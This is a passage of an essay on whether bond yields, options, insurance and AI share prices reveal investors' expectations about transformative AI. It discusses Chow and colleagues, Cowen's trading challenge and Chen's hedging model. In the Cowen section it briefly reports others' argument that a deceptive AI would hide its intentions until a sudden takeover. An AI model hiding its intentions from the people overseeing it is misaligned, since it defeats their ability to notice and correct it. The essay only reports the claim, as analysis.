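Critics of the interest-rate argument reply that if bond prices fall only on the day transformative AI arrives, a short seller's money is tied up until she is either dead or so rich that the profit barely matters. She could try to sell her position a year earlier, but the buyer would face the same problem. So a well-informed believer would spend more today instead of shorting bonds. Even a billionaire's extra spending is too small to move world interest rates, so yields would rise only once millions of ordinary savers changed their minds.

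A reader of Chow and colleagues' appendix similarly argued that traders who manage other people's money earn more by finding shares that will outperform others, and that no client pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. On this view, share prices could be about right relative to one another while interest rates are badly wrong.

The main reply is that bond prices should move years before AI arrives. In the earlier example, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $55.21 when the real interest rate is 2%. An investor sells it short and earns 2% on the proceeds. If everyone else ignores AI until it arrives in year ten, she gains about $65 then. If other investors instead decide in year five that AI has a 50% chance of arriving in year ten, the bond's price drops to $31.66. Her proceeds have grown to $60.96 by then, so she gains about $29 and has five years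 to spend it before AI might arrive.

She does need other investors to change their minds in time. Chow and colleagues think that anyone who refuses the trade for this reason must believe both that a hostile AI would take over almost overnight and that professional investors would miss every warning. The second belief is less extreme than they suggest, because investors could notice the warnings and still disagree about what they meant, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

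The critics' argument also assumes that money loses nearly all its value once transformative AI exists. If the economy grows by 30% a year for ten years, people become about 14 times richer. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, it would then be worth about 7% as much as it is today, so a bet that paid 20 to 1 would still be attractive. In Maresca's 2025 model of a race for wealth, money would matter even more than usual.

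But this reply also weakens the consumption-smoothing argument for high interest rates. If people will still want money after AI arrives, they have a reason to save for that time.

Price correction doesn't depend entirely on short sellers, because owners of long bonds can sell them. An investor who expects short AI timelines could swap a 30-year bond for one-year bonds and give up little. But many of the largest owners can't easily do this. Pension funds buy long bonds to match pensions due decades from now, and they would be short of money if they switched and rates then fell.

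The market's verdict therefore deserves more weight on questions where traders who are right get paid soon. A trader who correctly forecasts next year's chip sales can collect next year. If she correctly forecasts growth in the late 2030s, she depends on other investors coming to agree with her to profit before then. She could never collect on a correct forecast of sudden extinction.

### Cowen's challenge

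Tyler Cowen thinks people who predict an AI catastrophe should trade on it. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he argued that they could profit from early signs of trouble by betting on falling prices or larger price swings. Some had told him the catastrophe would come as a complete surprise, because a deceptive AI would hide its intentions. Cowen answered that this amounts to predicting that no future evidence will persuade any other investor, and he asked what they knew that was so hard to spread to others.

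Cowen makes a more specific suggestion in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026): keep one's ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if prices fall a long way. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which makes betting against shares a terrible idea, but also sees some risk that AI kills everyone, which makes such a bet pointless. Cowen argues that many disasters would pass through a period of great alarm, when the options would pay out and people could still use the money. Since few people who worry about AI buy these options, he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to get that bad.

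Whether the options are worth buying depends on how likely and how sudden the disaster is. Suppose a put pays 20 times its cost in a crash, and its price is fair for ordinary crashes. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is roughly 1% a year. If half of those catastrophes would start with a crash slow enough to collect on, AI adds 0.5% to the yearly chance of a payout, which is worth 10 cents per dollar spent. Investors tend to overpay for protection against crashes, so 10 cents may not cover the usual markup. For someone who sees a 30% chance within five years, the same calculation gives about 70 cents, and not buying any puts would be hard to explain. Cowen's challenge is therefore a good test only of people with very high near-term estimates.

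Many of the people he is addressing have already traded on their beliefs, in the opposite direction. Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* gives two common answers to the challenge: that believers bought Nvidia and got rich, and that nobody can bet on an event this unforeseeable. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that most of the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was bullish, including buying Nvidia and call options on index funds. He argues that both safety advocates and optimists expect AI to become extremely powerful, so the opposite of either view is that AI is a bubble. He also finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their investments don't distinguish them from the optimists.

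Insurance would be the natural way to bet on smaller disasters. But the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released a template in 2026 that excludes damage caused by generative AI from many claims, according to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. Insurers can't calculate a premium because the threats are too new for there to be much evidence on how often they occur. Their refusal to quote a price doesn't imply that they think the risk is small.

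The column suggests less direct trades, such as buying credit default swaps on regional banks vulnerable to AI-enabled hacking. Investors already seem to have priced in some of that threat, as shares in the security company CrowdStrike more than doubled in six months, reaching nearly 200 times forecast earnings.

### What each trade would earn

| Trade | AI is fast and benign | AI is fast and catastrophic | AI is slow | What ruins it |
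|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling long bonds short | Gains if yields rise | Gains only if other investors see it coming | Depends on everything else that moves yields | Yields fall and lenders demand collateral |
| Long-dated calls on a share index | Large gain if shares surge before expiry | Gains only if a boom comes first | Loses the price paid | The boom comes too late |
| AI shares | Gain if AI companies keep the profits | Gain until investors see the danger | Fall, because prices assume growth | Borrowed money, or too high a purchase price |
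| Borrowing to spend now | Easy to repay | Nobody left to repay | Full repayment out of ordinary income | Losing a job before the boom |
| Puts far below the market price | Lose the price paid | Gain if a crash comes first | Pay only in an ordinary crash | A sudden end, or many years without a crash |

**Selling long bonds short.** Chow and colleagues' 2023 model gives the amount the 30-year real rate would rise if investors adopted a particular timeline. It assumes an 85% chance that transformative AI brings growth of 30% a year and a 15% chance that it brings extinction. The last column shows the resulting loss on a 30-year bond that starts with a real yield of 2%.

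| What investors come to believe | Rise in the 30-year real rate | Fall in the bond's price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 points | 14% |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points | 28% |
| 45% chance by 2043 | about 3 points | 58% |
| 50% chance within ten years | 6.5 points | 84% |
| 50% chance within five years | 13 points | 97% |

A short seller could therefore profit even if other investors moved only a small part of the way towards her view. Whether those investors feared extinction or expected abundance would make little difference. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of misaligned AI in their model from 0% to 100%, the 30-year rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

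The danger is that yields fall before they rise. If the real rate dropped from 2% to −0.4%, its level at the start of 2022, the bond she had sold for $55 would cost $113 to buy back. Her lenders would demand more collateral long before that. She could also be right about AI and still lose money if AI lowers yields. According to the abstract of Maresca's 2026 paper on Marginal Revolution, the effect of AGI on yields is negative but muted at all maturities, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

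Investors can avoid selling Treasuries short by buying funds that bet against them. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund with three times the exposure would return 162% if rates rose by three points. But such funds multiply each day's price move, so they can lose money even if bond prices end where they started. If bonds rise by 10% one day and fall back the next, the fund loses 30% and then gains 27%, ending 11% lower.

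Anyone who made the basic trade when the essay appeared has done well. A bond paying an inflation-adjusted $100 after 30 years was worth about $62 at the end of 2022, when the real yield was 1.6%, and about $44 by late November 2026. But AI probably explains little of that fall. Chow and colleagues mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has publicly said he is, or was, short 30-year government bonds.

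**Call options.** Under the standard option-pricing model, a three-year call with a strike price of 150 on an index at 100 costs about $4 if volatility is 20% a year. The call pays $50 if AI doubles the index within three years, and nothing if the index doubles in the fourth year. The buyer can lose only the $4 and never has to post collateral, so she can buy a new call every three years and still come out ahead if the fifth one pays. The trade can also fail during an AI boom if higher interest rates hold share prices down.

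AI shares were the most profitable of these trades until the summer of 2026. Investors who owned them without debt could wait out a crash, but Aschenbrenner's fund had borrowed to buy its public shares and had to sell most of them in July. They are also the only one of these trades that depends directly on AI companies keeping the gains instead of passing them on to customers.

Borrowing to spend now works even if other investors never change their minds. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at 0% interest. At that rate she expects to repay $5 on average, and she should borrow at any rate up to 100%.

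At less extreme probabilities, the gain is small. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years justifies paying only about 0.35 percentage points more interest a year, and most households already pay a much larger premium over the government's rate. If AI progress turns out to be slow, someone who borrowed $100,000 at a real rate of 3% owes about $243,000 after 30 years. Repayments on an ordinary loan also start at once, so a borrower who loses her job to AI could default before the boom raises incomes. If Maresca's 2025 model is right, she will also enter the boom with less wealth and get a smaller share of the gains.

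### AI shares as insurance

High AI share prices could reflect fear as much as optimism. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen models investors who buy AI shares because they expect AI to reduce their other income. Most households can't buy stakes in private AI companies or in companies that don't exist yet, so listed AI shares are the best insurance they can get.

In the model, an AI "singularity" occurs with a small probability each year. Total consumption jumps by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends rise from 15% to 32% of the total, which makes them 3.2 times as large as before, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%.

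With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after its spending falls by a quarter (0.75 to the power of −4). The household therefore values a payment in that future as if that future were about three times as likely as it is. AI shares pay the most in that future, so their price rises the most. The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

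| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares if 20% of singularities cause extinction | Other shares in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% yearly chance, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. If the household shared fully in the gains, the same formula would give price-dividend ratios of about 9.1 and 8.8, so nearly all the difference comes from the demand for insurance. Extinction risk narrows the gap, because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect it.

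The model matches reality loosely at best. Its price-dividend multiples are far below that of the S&P 500, which traded at about 100 times its dividends in May 2026. Chen's main evidence for the relative premium is a comparison of the Nasdaq with the S&P 500, but both indexes contain many AI companies. Many of the workers who most need this insurance own few shares, so it is unclear how much of the demand for AI shares comes from them. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly the whole paper as an experiment, and says in the preface that one of its propositions is incorrect as stated.

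That proposition concerns households that can't insure themselves and so prefer to block AI, even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Chen says it holds if extinction risk is left out. The proposition suggests another answer to Cowen, since people who can't buy the protection they want may campaign for slower AI development instead of trading. If Chen is right about insurance, anyone who infers the probability of transformative AI from AI share prices will overestimate it.

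### What prices did before earlier technologies spread

Share prices can also fall because investors expect a technology to succeed. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that the US market declined in the late 1960s because investors thought the old technologies had lost momentum or would give way to computers. The companies that would profit from computers were not yet listed, so they added to the market's value only in the 1980s. In NBER's *Technology and the Stock Market*, Jovanovic reports that the market's total value fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45%.

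If a company earns $10 a year and investors require a return of 10%, it is worth $100 if they expect the profits to last forever. If they learn that a new technology will wipe out its profits after 15 years, its value drops to $76, although nothing in its accounts has changed. The rival that will replace it may not exist yet. If share prices were low in the 1970s for this reason, an outsider who took them as a sign that investors expected little from computers would have drawn the opposite of the right conclusion.

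Hobijn and Jovanovic develop this explanation in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001). Their 2000 working paper assumes that investors anticipated the computer revolution by early 1973, so it isn't strong evidence of investors' foresight. They argue that their theory explains some facts that oil-price shocks and bubbles don't. But the 1970s also brought high inflation and a recession, and share prices alone can't show which of these causes mattered most.

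*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains why shares in a new industry might soar and then crash even if investors are rational. While few firms use a new technology, its failure would hurt only its own investors, who can spread that risk by owning other shares. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, investors can't avoid the risk, so they demand a higher return, which pushes share prices down.

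Suppose a share is expected to pay 200 in ten years. Discounted at 6% a year, it is worth 112. Good news raises the expected payment to 250 and the discount rate to 7%, and the price climbs to 127. More good news raises the payment to 275, but by now the technology affects everybody and the discount rate is 10%, so the price falls to 106. Investors in the model never expect the crash, and economists see this rise and fall later because they study the technologies that succeeded.

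Pástor and Veronesi found matching evidence for the internet. Nasdaq shares fell much further than older companies' shares, and both reached their low in 2002. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to general market moves doubled between 1997 and 2002, and US productivity growth then sped up sharply. They found a similar pattern for railways. Shares fell before and during 1857, railway shares fell more, and the railways expanded west of the Mississippi at about that time. But there was also a banking panic in 1857, which would have lowered share prices regardless of the railways.

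Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with Pástor and Veronesi's code. They found that share prices in the model crash only if the decision whether to adopt the technology must be made on a single fixed date. Just before that date, a small piece of news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, which makes the discount rate jump. If firms can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds up gradually and share prices rise throughout. They also found that Nasdaq companies' profitability fell sharply as their share prices collapsed, whereas the theory requires prices to fall while expected profits are still rising.

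In March 2026, Gutierrez and Ready saw AI companies' profits and share prices rising together, which they counted against Pástor and Veronesi's theory. By December, Nvidia's profit had doubled in a year, but its shares had lost around 40% since early October. This seems to fit the theory better, though investors had also lowered their expectations of future orders because of debt and data-centre permits. A crash in AI shares can therefore be read in at least two ways, as a sign that AI has disappointed or that it now matters to everyone.

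Bond investors did not foresee the end of the internet boom any better. Ten-year TIPS yielded about 4.4% in January 2000, and a recession began the following year.

### Markets compared with forecasters

Todd's scoring of past predictions showed that forecasters have clearly tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. The median AI timelines from Metaculus and Ajeya Cotra have also shortened by years. A forecaster who expects her timeline to keep shortening should shorten it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests a bias.

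Investors have made similar mistakes about the AI business. A reader of Chow and colleagues' appendix put Nvidia's value at $400 billion around the time the essay came out. At an ordinary return of 10% a year, it would have reached about $580 billion by December 2026, but it was worth about $3.6 trillion, even after the autumn crash. Nvidia is an unfair test because it was chosen in hindsight as the boom's great winner. Traders also underestimated demand for chips when they sold Nvidia over DeepSeek's model in January 2025.

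Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, and investors priced Nvidia too low for the chip orders that followed. Neither error shows that bond investors underestimated growth, because US productivity data so far show no widespread effect from AI. Forecasts of rapid AI progress have done well on capability, but the evidence on economic growth does not yet support them and may never do so. Someone could reasonably rely on specialists for when capable AI will arrive and still give bond yields a good deal of weight on how fast the economy will grow.

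It is too early to judge how well the bond market has predicted AI, because a 30-year yield from the end of 2022 depends on what happens until 2052. Most forecasts of general AI also won't resolve for years. Forecasting platforms ask about AI directly, so nobody has to separate its effect from those of inflation, deficits or the value of a dollar in a future crisis. But their participants have little or no money at stake, so Chow and colleagues don't expect the platforms to be as efficient as financial markets.

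Chow and colleagues would like to see contracts that combine the strengths of both, such as bonds whose payments depend on GDP many years ahead. The price of such a bond would depend much more directly on expected growth, but it would still be hard to interpret, because the bond would pay most in a future where everyone was already rich and nothing if nobody survived.
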